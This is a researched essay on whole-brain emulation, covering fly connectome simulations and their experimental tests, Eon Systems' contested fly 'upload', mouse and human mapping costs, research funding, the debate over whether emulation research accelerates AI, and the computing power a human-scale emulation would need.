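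The team tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 helps extend its proboscis, the tubular mouthpart. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100. The model also identified all ten cell types that earlier experiments had found to respond to sugar. It was less accurate at predicting which of those types feeding depends on, identifying three of the five.

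Some of the model's predictions were new. One was that a class of taste neurons previously linked to an attraction to salt would suppress feeding. When the team activated those neurons with light in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar. In a separate circuit for grooming the antennae, the model predicted that one group of sensory neurons would fail to excite a particular cell despite having 78 synapses onto it, and imaging confirmed this too.

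Altogether the team checked 164 predictions against experiments, and 91% agreed. Most of these were claims about individual cell types, such as whether a cell responds to water or whether silencing it reduces feeding. The largest group came from one experiment, in which they activated 106 cell types in real flies and watched for the proboscis:

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
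| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. But most cell types have nothing to do with the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. Of the fourteen that do, it identified ten. Without this experiment, the model's overall accuracy falls to 84%, which is probably a fairer measure of its performance on the circuits it was built to study.

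Press accounts have misreported these figures as measures of how accurately a model reproduces a fly's behaviour. Futurism wrote that the model predicted a simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, and Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) attributes "91% behavior accuracy" to a later simulated fly that has a body. Shiu and colleagues' model had no body, and the 91% is the share of their tested predictions that were correct.

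Every neuron in the model is silent until something drives it, so inhibiting a silent cell has no effect. The researchers suspect this is why the model missed a cell type called Phantom, which may promote feeding by shutting off another inhibitory neuron. The model also leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides and internal states such as hunger, and the researchers did not expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate.

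### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed while a cloud of dots representing its brain flickered next to it. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a blog post from later that month, explains how the system worked. When the virtual fly touched sugar or gathered dust, Eon's software activated the matching sensory neurons in Shiu and colleagues' model and ran the model for 15 milliseconds. It then read a few hand-picked neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and translated their activity into instructions such as "turn left" or "groom". Controllers in an existing body model, which could already make it walk and groom, carried out these instructions. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the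 nerve cord carry out the brain's commands, and Eon simulated none of them.

Preserving Hope's main criticism is that the brain model may have been unnecessary, because a short script that made the body groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) was more modest than the announcement, calling the fly "very much a work-in-progress". Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*.

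Researchers at the University of Washington responded with a parody, *The digital sphinx*. They connected the worm's 302-neuron connectome to a fly's body through an artificial neural network, and trained that network until the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the fly's good walking was no evidence that the worm's wiring was suited to walking. Reviewers liked the point but wanted more proof. One asked the team to repeat the exercise with shuffled wiring, and two noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the trained network might have been using a real feature of the worm's wiring.

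Andregg has defended the claim by saying that uploading comes in degrees. Fidelity does come in degrees, but claiming any degree of it requires a test that the emulated brain could fail. After the announcement, Carboncopies, the foundation where Linssen and Koene work, called for agreed success criteria. One useful test is to scramble the connectome and check whether the behaviour persists.

### Running the fly's wiring without training

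Better maps made such a test possible. On 3 September 2026 an international team published the connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in the journal *Cell*. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that it contains more than 166,000 neurons, and MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) notes that researchers can now compare male and female brains synapse by synapse. Hobbyists soon posted videos of the male's nervous system playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code behind several and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one song and could not play others.

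Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, did a more careful experiment with a similar map from a female. They simulated 172,433 neurons using Shiu and colleagues' parameter values unchanged. They then tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, after writing down the pass mark for each. To pass, a pathway had to respond correctly and stop doing so when they rewired the network at random.

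Seven passed, including the suppression of feeding by bitter tastes, which the team had expected to fail. Four more worked only in part or after a change, and four failed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's incoming synapses. Two steering pathways that passed excited the legs on the expected side, but in the simulated body this would have turned the fly the wrong way.

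They also put the network in a body and let twenty simulated flies search for 32 odour sources behind walls. With the real wiring, the flies reached 95% of the sources. With random rewiring that kept each neuron's number of connections, they reached 18%, and without the smell-learning mushroom body, 11%. A random walk reached 7%.

These numbers overstate what the brain model did. A hand-written rule determined the direction of the odour, and the body model supplied the walking pattern. For steering towards the odour, the connectome mainly contributed a single number, positive if the fly should approach and negative if it should avoid. When the team fixed that number at a suitable positive value, flies without a mushroom body found every source in a simpler arena. Still, the real wiring produced a useful number and the scrambled wiring mostly did not, and Eon's demonstration provided no such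 evidence.

The model's worst fault was in its sense of smell. An odour activated 68% of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, and the cells kept firing after the odour had gone. The team traced this to a loop of excitatory connections. Cutting one class of synapse to 15% of its assumed strength reduced the share of cells activated to about 7%.

That repair also changed what the model could learn. The team added a rule that weakened some of the mushroom body's connections whenever a punishment signal arrived. After training with an odour and the signal together, none of the twenty flies approached the odour. In the unrepaired model, however, the signal alone had the same effect, because the Kenyon cells fired constantly. The flies learned to associate the odour with punishment only after the repair. Both versions would have passed a test that checked only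 whether trained flies avoided the odour.

### Zebrafish and mice

A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons and a transparent head, so researchers can film almost its whole brain at work. ZAPBench, a 2025 benchmark, contains two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one fish, recorded about once a second while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. Models forecast what the neurons will do next, and their score is the average gap between forecast and recording.

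One model that learned directly from the video beat models that tracked each neuron separately, but only when forecasting from a short stretch of past activity. On a type of task absent from its training data, it forecast the next second more accurately than later ones. Training it first on two other fish did not improve its forecasts. The model doesn't include the fish's wiring, body or senses, so it is a simulation rather than an emulation.

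The dataset will become more useful once it includes the wiring of the same fish. In September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected that wiring map in about a year. In September 2026 Live Science still listed larval zebrafish brains among the next targets of the scientists who made the male fly map. Another team had imaged a different larva's whole brain by 2022, and software has traced its neurons, but proofreading will probably take a few more years.

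Researchers used a partial wiring map of one larval fish's brain to build a simple model of about 3,000 brainstem neurons, around 2.4% of the brain. The model predicted how strongly different groups of cells respond to eye position, and its predictions matched the pattern recorded in twenty other fish. One animal's wiring can therefore help predict activity in others, at least in a circuit this simple.

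In 2025 the MICrONS project published the largest dense map of mouse brain tissue so far, covering a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses but only 0.2% of the brain's volume, and people have proofread a small fraction of the cells. Current mapping projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, which is still only 2 or 3% of the brain. Models are also partial, such as one Schons describes with 50,000 neurons from a column of the visual cortex. Where modellers lack measured connections, they generate them from statistics about which types of cell tend to connect.

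### What the animals suggest about human brains

For their 2025 survey, Zanichelli and colleagues scored models of all these animals, and of humans, from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all ten, and some features were missing from every model. Builders have generally improved a model on one dimension by sacrificing another. BAAIWorm simulates neurons in detail but includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons, the fly models include nearly all the neurons but treat them as identical, and the human-scale model at Fudan relies on guessed wiring.

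The time between mapping a brain and having a useful model of it has shrunk. BAAIWorm appeared 38 years after the worm's connectome, while Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly brain appeared in the same month as the fly's connectome. Fly modellers could reuse decades of software and experiments, and anyone modelling a larger brain will be able to reuse the fly modellers' work too. But getting a first model sooner does not necessarily shorten the time it takes to correct that model's defects.

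No animal has completed that second stage. The fly is closest to having started it, though its models may not quite meet the minimum for an emulation because they lack a real diversity of cell types. If Shiu and colleagues' model counts as the first defective fly emulation, the fly's transition has lasted two years so far, which is only a lower limit on its full length. Before Eon's announcement, many fly neuroscientists thought a true upload of a fly was probably decades away, according to Preserving Hope.

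There is also no steady rate of improvement to project forward. The closest thing to a repeated test is Minnick and colleagues' model, which applied the same rules as Shiu and colleagues' earlier model to a different fly's wiring. The newer model added a nerve cord, a body and a simple form of learning, but tasting water no longer triggered feeding. One possible reason is that the software behind the newer map misses many synapses. It finds about 37 outgoing connections per Kenyon cell, while an earlier map has about 200.

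Fixing one fault sometimes caused another. Minnick and colleagues found that certain steering neurons work by reducing activity in the legs, which they can't do if the legs' neurons are already silent. Adding a little random input to every neuron restored some of the steering, but the response to sugar became too weak to pass. A human emulation will have far more circuits that can interfere with one another in this way.

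On the other hand, the repairs were quick to make. The team corrected the sense of smell by changing one number, and restored an escape pathway by adding an electrical connection on each side. If human emulations mostly need changes like these, the transition could be short. The hard part was knowing what to change. The team knew about the electrical connection because biologists had found it in living flies, and recognised the faulty smell response because others had measured the normal one. Nobody has comparable measurements for most human circuits.

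A version of the fly project scaled up to a mouse or human would lack much of the evidence that exposed the fly model's errors. Flies have thousands of identifiable cell types, many with known roles, and researchers can switch them on and off almost at will. In mice, researchers can record about 1% of the neurons at once, and in humans far fewer. This lack of evidence is a weakness in the claim by Eon's cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross, quoted in Futurism, that the challenge of emulating a mouse is now "one of scale, not of kind".

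Builders would therefore have to rely on rules learned in animals, and the early evidence on how well such rules carry over is mixed. The fly model's parameters worked fairly well on a second fly without retuning, but data from other fish did not improve the zebrafish forecasts. A stricter test would be to record a fly's brain activity, scan the brain, and have a team that has never seen the recordings predict them from the scan alone.

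## Research funding and the cost of brain data

Recording an animal's brain activity and then mapping the same brain is expensive, even for a tiny animal. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia campus in Virginia are doing both with the zebrafish larva whose recordings make up ZAPBench. Schons reports that they needed hundreds of attempts and the work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. He expects later fish to cost much less.

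More funding could pay for better brain data, which would help builders find and correct the faults in an emulation. How much this would shorten the transition depends on how many of the delays come from a shortage of data.

### What the money buys

Spending more on microscopes and tracing reduces the number of broken neurons, merged neurons and missed synapses in the wiring map. Recordings of the same animal's brain activity help to show whether a model built on the map is right. If the wiring comes from one fish and the recordings from another, a mismatch could mean either that the model is faulty or that the two fish differ. Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets that combine wiring and recordings from the same animal "exceptionally rare". The few that exist often lack the molecular labels that modellers need to work out how strong a synapse is.

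Mapping several animals of the same species shows how much their brains vary. Up to half of the connections can differ between two worms of the same age, so a modeller with a single map cannot tell which connections every worm needs and which are peculiar to that animal. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of animals, so ten worms give an estimate of a connection's typical strength about three times as precise as one worm does, and a hundred worms give one ten times as precise.

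Rich data from small animals could also show which details an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend measuring activity, wiring and chemistry in the same individual worms, fish and flies. Modellers could then build a detailed emulation, remove one feature at a time, such as neuropeptides or gap junctions, and see whether its predictions for other animals get worse. If removing a feature makes no difference, researchers may not need to measure it in a human brain.

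Learning how many molecular labels an accurate model needs could save a lot of money. Schons thinks it may need hundreds. Current methods can stain about five kinds of protein in one imaging pass, so 200 labels would mean imaging the whole brain forty times. He estimates that about $100 million would pay for a production line to record and scan many adult insects or young fish, which would settle such questions by experiment.

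### The price of a traced neuron

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent projects on fruit flies and larval zebrafish have brought this down to about $100. Rodent neurons are much larger and more heavily branched, and proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for each. Schons calculates that mapping a whole brain would cost about a billion dollars if the full price per neuron, from tissue to finished wiring, fell to $10 for a mouse or one cent for a human. Proofreading a rodent neuron now costs about 100 times that full price for a mouse.

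| Map | Price per neuron | Neurons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worm | $16,500 | 300 | $5 million |
| Fruit fly, recent price | $100 | 140,000 | $14 million |
| Mouse, proofreading only | $1,000 | 70 million | $70 billion |
| Mouse, target price | $10 | 70 million | $700 million |
| Human, target price | $0.01 | 86 billion | $860 million |

Proofreading is expensive because people do it by hand. Schons says a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to check, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, checking the mouse's 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million people one year of full-time work.

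The price fell from $16,500 to $100 in about 38 years, halving roughly every five years. At the same rate, rodent prices would fall from $1,000 to $10 in about 34 years and to one cent in about 86 years. This trend is a poor basis for a forecast, because the early and late prices are for different animals and the methods have changed abruptly. But it shows that a cheap human map depends on progress much faster than the historical average.

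### Cheaper ways to map a brain

Three recent methods might provide that progress. PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in May 2025, automates much of the proofreading. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already proofread, to recognize how real neurons branch and curve. When the software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how plausible the resulting neuron looks, and the software rejects low-scoring joins. According to Schons, this cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. At the old rate of progress, a reduction that large would have taken 33 years.

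PATHFINDER judges neurons by how typical their shape is, so it may do worst on unusual ones. A few such mistakes might not matter for a generic emulation, but they could matter more for an emulation of a specific person whose brain had been altered by a stroke or a developmental disorder. Builders would need to check PATHFINDER on that kind of tissue before relying on it.

In expansion microscopy, technicians infuse brain tissue with a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, then add water so that the tissue swells to as much as twenty times its original width. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate points closer than about 200 nanometres, but in tissue enlarged twentyfold that distance corresponds to 10 nanometres of the original brain, which is fine enough to trace neurons without an electron microscope. Light microscopes can also show colours, so technicians can stain the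 receptors and transmitters that electron microscopes mostly miss.

Expanding brain tissue twentyfold in each direction for light microscopy increases its volume 8,000 times, so a mouse brain of half a cubic centimetre would fill about four litres. The most advanced version of the method for tracing densely packed neurons took six and a half hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of original tissue. At that speed, imaging a whole mouse brain in a year would take about 370 light microscopes, compared with about 80 of the fastest electron microscopes. The light microscopes cost a few hundred thousand dollars each, while the electron microscopes can cost up to $10 million. Much faster light microscopes exist, but nobody has yet combined their speed with the resolution needed for tracing.

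E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. It gives each neuron a random combination of proteins, which act as a barcode, and stains the proteins with coloured antibodies. Twenty such proteins, each present or absent, would form about a million combinations. Several mouse neurons would share each barcode, but two with the same barcode would rarely be side by side. Software could also use the barcodes to match the same neuron on both sides of a torn slice, where shape alone might not help.

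Barcodes will be harder to use in people than in mice. Neurons have to make the barcode proteins themselves, so researchers must deliver the genes while the brain is alive. They do this routinely in mice, but a human volunteer would need gene therapy throughout the brain some time before death. Human maps may therefore have to rely more on software like PATHFINDER.

### Five years or fifteen for a mouse

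In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published an estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain. According to Schons's summary, imaging would take twenty electron microscopes about five years, cost $200 million to $300 million and produce about 500 petabytes of data. Human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, based on a fairly low price of $100 to $300 per neuron. The whole project could take up to 17 years.

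Schons found brain emulation absurd when he first considered these figures. By 2026 he had changed his mind, and wrote that the three new methods could lead to a full mouse map in about five years for $100 million. Later in the same essay, he estimated that the first mouse map would cost in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, assuming that proofreading becomes almost fully automatic, and that each further mouse would cost tens of millions.

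The higher figure is easier to defend. An eightyfold reduction would cut Wellcome's proofreading costs to between $90 million and $260 million. Adding its imaging costs would bring the total to roughly $290 million to $560 million. Reaching $100 million would also require much cheaper imaging, probably through expansion microscopy, or barcodes good enough to remove most of the remaining proofreading. No one has used these methods together on a whole mammalian brain.

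The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* is more cautious, reporting that researchers expect a map of the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years. It says that mapping the fly's brain, which is the size of a poppy seed, took hundreds of scientists and a worldwide community of proofreaders six years, even with AI tools.

The two estimates may conflict less than they seem to. The work might take five years once it was funded and the methods worked at full scale, while the estimate of 10 to 15 years probably includes time to find the money and make the methods reliable. The public timetable is closer to the longer estimate. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began BRAIN CONNECTS, which aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. If imaging and tracing the rest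 then took another five years, the map would be ready in 2038, twelve years from now.

All these estimates are for a map, which is only one part of a mouse emulation.

### Who does the work and who pays

Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people working directly on emulation, and no more than about 5,000 worldwide when they include the neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. They write that the field is so small that one person's arrival or departure can noticeably change its direction. Most of these people work in separate academic laboratories. Funding aimed specifically at emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

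Enthusiasm for whole-brain emulation also varies by place. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at Harvard and MIT who wants to build a digital brain from small-animal data, said in a TEDxMIT talk that people in Silicon Valley "lean forward" when he mentions it, while people in Boston tend to give him suspicious looks, according to the McGovern Institute. Boston has many of the laboratories that collect the data, and Silicon Valley has much of the private money.

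Public money mostly supports emulation indirectly, by paying for tools and brain maps that neuroscientists want for other reasons. A major source is the US BRAIN Initiative, which began in 2013. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that the initiative's budget peaked at $680 million in 2023, fell by 40% in a year, and recovered to $429 million in 2026. The Transmitter also reports that $195 million of the 2026 budget came from the 21st Century Cures Act, whose ten years of funding for the initiative end that year. Unless Congress replaces that money, the initiative will have about $234 million in 2027, a fall of 45%.

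In a letter to Congress, 150 organisations asked for $468 million. By early December 2026 Congress had not settled the 2027 budget, and the temporary funding law was due to expire on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a 0.2% increase for NIH as a whole, and AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026) reports that the Senate has proposed an extra $500 million. Neither figure shows how much the BRAIN Initiative would get.

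Money that Congress approves can also be slow to reach laboratories. By July 2026, three-quarters of the way through the financial year, NIH had committed only about half its budget, according to NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026). A former NIH official told NPR that an extra layer of political review kept sending back signed awards. Such delays especially harm work that depends on living animals and trained staff, because a laboratory has to support both while it waits for the grant.

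The grants are also small for the task. In August 2026 the BRAIN Initiative gave teams of three to six investigators 38 days to apply for around $1 million a year, as The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reports. At that rate, a grant would take a century to reach the $100 million that Schons wants for small brains. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that emulation needs start-ups and focused research organisations, nonprofits like E11 Bio that employ a full-time team to build one tool or dataset. Both would need steady funding for many years.

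Private investors have recently put much larger sums into brain-inspired technology. In June 2026 the start-up Flourish raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The round exceeds the BRAIN Initiative's budget for the year. But Flourish wants to build AI that uses less electricity, which doesn't require a faithful copy of a brain. Its data might still help emulation if the company published them.

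### What happened with two large budgets

Two large European projects have already tried to simulate brains. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, started one of them, the Blue Brain Project, in 2005, mostly with Swiss government money. In 2009 he said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2015 his team published a detailed model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with 31,000 neurons. They had no connectome of that tissue, so their software generated the wiring from the shapes of sampled neurons and statistics about how such cells connect. The project ended in 2024 without a model of a whole human brain.

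The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013, initially under Markram's leadership, and planned to spend about €1 billion over ten years. Within a year, hundreds of neuroscientists had signed an open letter criticising its narrow scientific aims and its management, and threatening a boycott. After mediation, the project changed its leadership and turned towards shared infrastructure such as brain atlases, simulation software and computing services. It ended in 2023, having spent about €600 million. Researchers still use its atlases and software, but it did not produce a human emulation, even a defective one.

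These projects show that a large budget is not enough. Both set out to build big models before anyone could collect the wiring data and recordings needed to constrain them, and more computers could not make up for the missing data. The Human Brain Project also divided its money among more than a hundred institutions, whose work included medicine, robotics and brain-like computer chips.

The two projects are weaker evidence about what the same sum would achieve today. Neither tried to map every synapse in a mammalian brain, and in 2013 no one had done that even for an adult fly. Spending €600 million on mapping mouse brains with current methods would test something they didn't. The fly connectome suggests that a project with one well-defined product and a proven method can deliver it. A dependable emulation is much less well defined, because nobody yet knows which details it needs and there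 are no agreed tests for it to pass. A project to repair a defective human emulation could therefore run into some of the same trouble as the Human Brain Project.

### What money can shorten

Scanning is the easiest step to speed up. With a microscope that combined the best current speed and resolution, imaging a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 instruments and between 1,000 and 2,000 laboratory workers. Doing it in three months would take about four times as many of each. Chemistry limits how much faster the work can go. Technicians would cut the brain into roughly 1.2 million blocks, and each block would need four or five days to set, swell, absorb the stain and be imaged, however many were processed at once. Preparing the whole brain would probably take at least several weeks.

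Scans after the first matter most for the move from defective to dependable emulation. Most of the initial cost is equipment, so later scans are cheaper. If the first mouse map costs $300 million and each later one $30 million, doubling the original budget would pay for ten more. Extrapolating from mice at today's prices, Schons estimates that the first human map would cost about a hundred billion dollars and each later one tens of billions. He expects prices to fall well below this before anyone attempts a human map.

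The price of the first brain map helps determine when the first human emulation arrives, and the price of the next few affects how quickly its builders can correct it. A funder who could only just afford the first map might end up with a defective emulation and no money to collect the data needed to explain its faults. The transition could then stall for years, even though researchers knew what to measure.

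Money can also pay for experiments on learning, though nobody knows how many the modellers will need. Researchers could grow a neuron in a dish, stimulate it in a known way, preserve it and measure how its molecules had changed. At $30 to $100 per measurement, plus equipment, a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own simple rule. Modellers are more likely to need a hundred million if a neuron's learning also depends on its neighbours, hormones and recent history. Neurons in a dish may also learn differently from neurons in a brain, and a larger budget alone would not resolve that uncertainty.

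Other steps have to happen in order. A cultured neuron needs one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on it. Modellers need a plausible learning rule before a test on an emulated mouse can tell them much, and they would want the mouse to work before they scanned a human. If *S* is the time taken by steps that must follow one another, *P* the time taken by work that can be divided up, and *k* the increase in capacity that extra money buys, the transition takes

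T = S + P/*k*

years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a transition would take 20 years with ordinary funding, of which 12 went on scanning and repeats and 8 on steps in sequence. Ten times the capacity would cut it to 9.2 years. A hundred times the capacity would cut it only to 8.1.

A rich project could also cut some of those eight years by working on several possibilities at once. It could test five candidate learning rules in parallel, stain for more proteins than it expected to need, or keep spare tissue for later study. The extra measurements would be wasteful if the first guess was right, but they would save years if it was wrong and the project would otherwise need a new brain.

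It is harder to increase the number of skilled staff, because Schons says the necessary know-how takes years or decades of hands-on training. If funding rose tenfold next year, the same few hundred people would have to both run the experiments and train the newcomers. Steady funding that began before the first human emulation could therefore shorten the transition more than the same amount spent in a rush afterwards.

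Delays caused by undiscovered biology are the hardest to shorten with more funding. Suppose an emulated man slowly loses interest in everything, and the cause is a signalling molecule that no one thought to measure. His builders could pay for every test they had thought of and still not find it. More money would help them try more ideas, but they would still have to come up with the right one.

### The argument for withholding funds

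Some people who believe that advanced AI could wipe out humanity argue that nobody should fund emulation research, because of what researchers would discover on the way. They do not necessarily object to emulations themselves, and some think a faithful emulated human could help make AI safe.

The argument is that any project must produce partial emulations before a complete one. These might include an accurate model of how a single neuron learns or a working copy of one circuit in the cortex. If they contain the mechanisms that make humans intelligent, AI developers could copy those mechanisms into their own systems long before anyone had emulated a whole brain. On this view, funding emulation does harm until the project succeeds completely, and most projects will never get that far. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because a project of this size would need many laboratories and suppliers,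 and staff would take what they had learned to other jobs.

Flourish provides some support for this argument. One of its neuroscientists has said the company wants brain data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm", so partial results already have at least one well-funded buyer.

The reply is that emulation research would speed up AI very little. Neural networks were inspired by the brain, but most of the advances behind modern AI, including the transformer architecture used in language models, owe little or nothing to neuroscience. One rough calculation attributes 3% of AI progress to neuroscience and treats $100 million of emulation research as about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2%, so the investment would bring advanced AI closer by about 0.8 days for each year remaining until it arrives. More generous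 assumptions raise this to about four days.

Those who want to withhold funds can answer that the past is a poor guide. AI developers may have borrowed little from neuroscience because neuroscientists have not yet understood the useful parts. Researchers close to a working emulation would, by definition, understand much more. The calculation partly allows for this, since its high estimate roughly corresponds to a 20% chance each decade of a discovery that advances AI by five years. But the 20% is a guess, and the disagreement is about whether it should be much higher.

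The estimate of 0.8 days is for a $100 million project. If a programme costing tens of billions came to dominate the relevant neuroscience, its share would approach 100% instead of 7%, and the same method would give about eleven days a year. The reply is fairly convincing at the $100 million scale, because the effect stays small even with large errors in the assumptions. It is less convincing for a full human programme, because nobody has a good estimate of what AI developers would learn from a nearly complete model of the brain.

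Even some people who make the argument see less danger in connectomics than in research on how neurons learn, since a wiring diagram shows little about the brain's learning rules. If funders took this view, they might fund maps but not work on plasticity. The first human emulations could then arrive roughly on schedule, but they would be unable to form memories, and the research needed to make them dependable would have barely begun.

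## Computing power

A computer running an emulation must recalculate the state of the emulated neurons and synapses thousands of times for each second of simulated time. Builders need enough computing power to run an emulation once before even a defective one can exist. They need more to correct it, because they have to run it repeatedly with different settings, sometimes through long stretches of simulated life.

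### How much arithmetic a brain needs

The arithmetic depends on the level of detail. Synapses usually account for most of it:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × operations per update × updates per second

The neurons add a smaller amount of computation. Zanichelli and colleagues consider two models of the human brain. In the simpler one, each neuron is a single unit, as in Shiu and colleagues' fly model. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five compartments, so the voltage can differ between its branches, and the model calculates how ions flow through the membrane. Its synapses temporarily strengthen or weaken after use. Neither model can form long-term memories.

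The table below shows the calculation for both cases at 10,000 updates a second. The figures come from the 2025 report and its published data, except for the one operation per synapse in the simple case, which is an assumption and the lowest possible number.

| | Simplest neurons | Five-compartment neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per neuron per second | 4,000 to 40,000 | 3.45 million |
| All 86 billion neurons | up to 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
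| Operations per synapse per update | 1 (assumed) | 8 |
| All 170 trillion synapses | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Total operations per second | about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Synapses outnumber neurons by about 2,000 to one, so they account for 98% of the arithmetic even in the detailed case. The number of synapses in a human brain is uncertain. If the average neuron had 10,000 synapses, both totals would be about five times higher.

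In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that whole-brain emulation would require between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, performed about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on a standard test, according to Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*. That is about 2,000 times the lowest estimate, but the highest estimate is still about half a trillion times LineShine's speed.

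### Why the processors spend their time waiting

Counting only arithmetic, LineShine could run the simpler human case at the speed of a real brain. But a processor must fetch each synapse's state from memory before updating it, and the fetching takes much longer than the update. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, reading all 170 trillion of them 10,000 times a second requires moving 27 billion billion bytes a second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second but read only about three trillion bytes. The five-compartment case would need about 209,000 H100s for the arithmetic and nine million to read the synapses fast enough.

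For decades, processing speed has grown faster than the speed of memory and of the links between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and link speed 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates multiply processing speed by about 59,000, memory speed by 110 and link speed by 29.

The network links between chips are a problem because neurons on one chip send spikes to neurons on thousands of others. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this traffic in a human-scale simulation and found that the average message was 357 bytes. Network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes, so messages this small would use only about 4% of a link's capacity. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) also identifies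 the exchange of spikes between machines as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons.

An "event-driven" program avoids much of this work. Most neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so nothing happens at a typical synapse during most of the 10,000 updates. The program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how its state has changed since the previous spike. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this could cut the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude. The saving is smaller when neurons fire often, and the method doesn't suit neurons with detailed ion channels, whose voltages change continuously. The synapses also still take up just as much memory, so the number of chips needed then depends mainly on how many synapses each chip can hold.

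### Recent large simulations

The Fudan simulation has as many neurons as a human brain, but it doesn't count as an emulation because its wiring is guessed. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal version December 2024) describes how it was built. The team scanned one of its members with MRI and divided his brain into about 24,000 small blocks. The scan gave a rough estimate of how strongly each pair of blocks was connected, but not of the direction in which signals travelled. Software then connected individual neurons to match these estimates. The resulting simulation had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs).

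The model took 65 seconds to compute one second of brain time when its neurons fired about seven times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired about thirty times. Schons reports that it ran for about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of real speed, which would have taken ten hours. Because high firing rates slow the computation, a defective emulation stuck in something like a seizure would probably run more slowly than a healthy one.

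The model's activity at rest closely matched the MRI recordings, with an average correlation of 0.93, but the team had continually adjusted it to follow those same recordings. When they fed signals into its visual area to imitate the man looking at pictures and rating them, the average correlation across the brain was 0.53. The team tuned a much smaller network of 200 million neurons and found that larger networks with the same settings produced very similar scan signals, so the match isn't evidence that the other 85.8 billion neurons made the model more faithful.

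Lu and colleagues estimate that ten times as many synapses would need about nine times the hardware. They list learning and the time spikes take to travel among the missing features.

Feng and colleagues ran a larger model in 2026, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on most of LineShine. The simulation sustained about 24 million billion operations a second, about 1% of the processors' theoretical maximum. They reported operations per second rather than speed relative to a living brain, so the result can't be compared directly with Fudan's 1/120.

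The researchers reduced the delays by bundling many spikes into one message. The software has time to do this because spikes in their model take 76 time steps to arrive on average. Bundling made the program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with standard methods.

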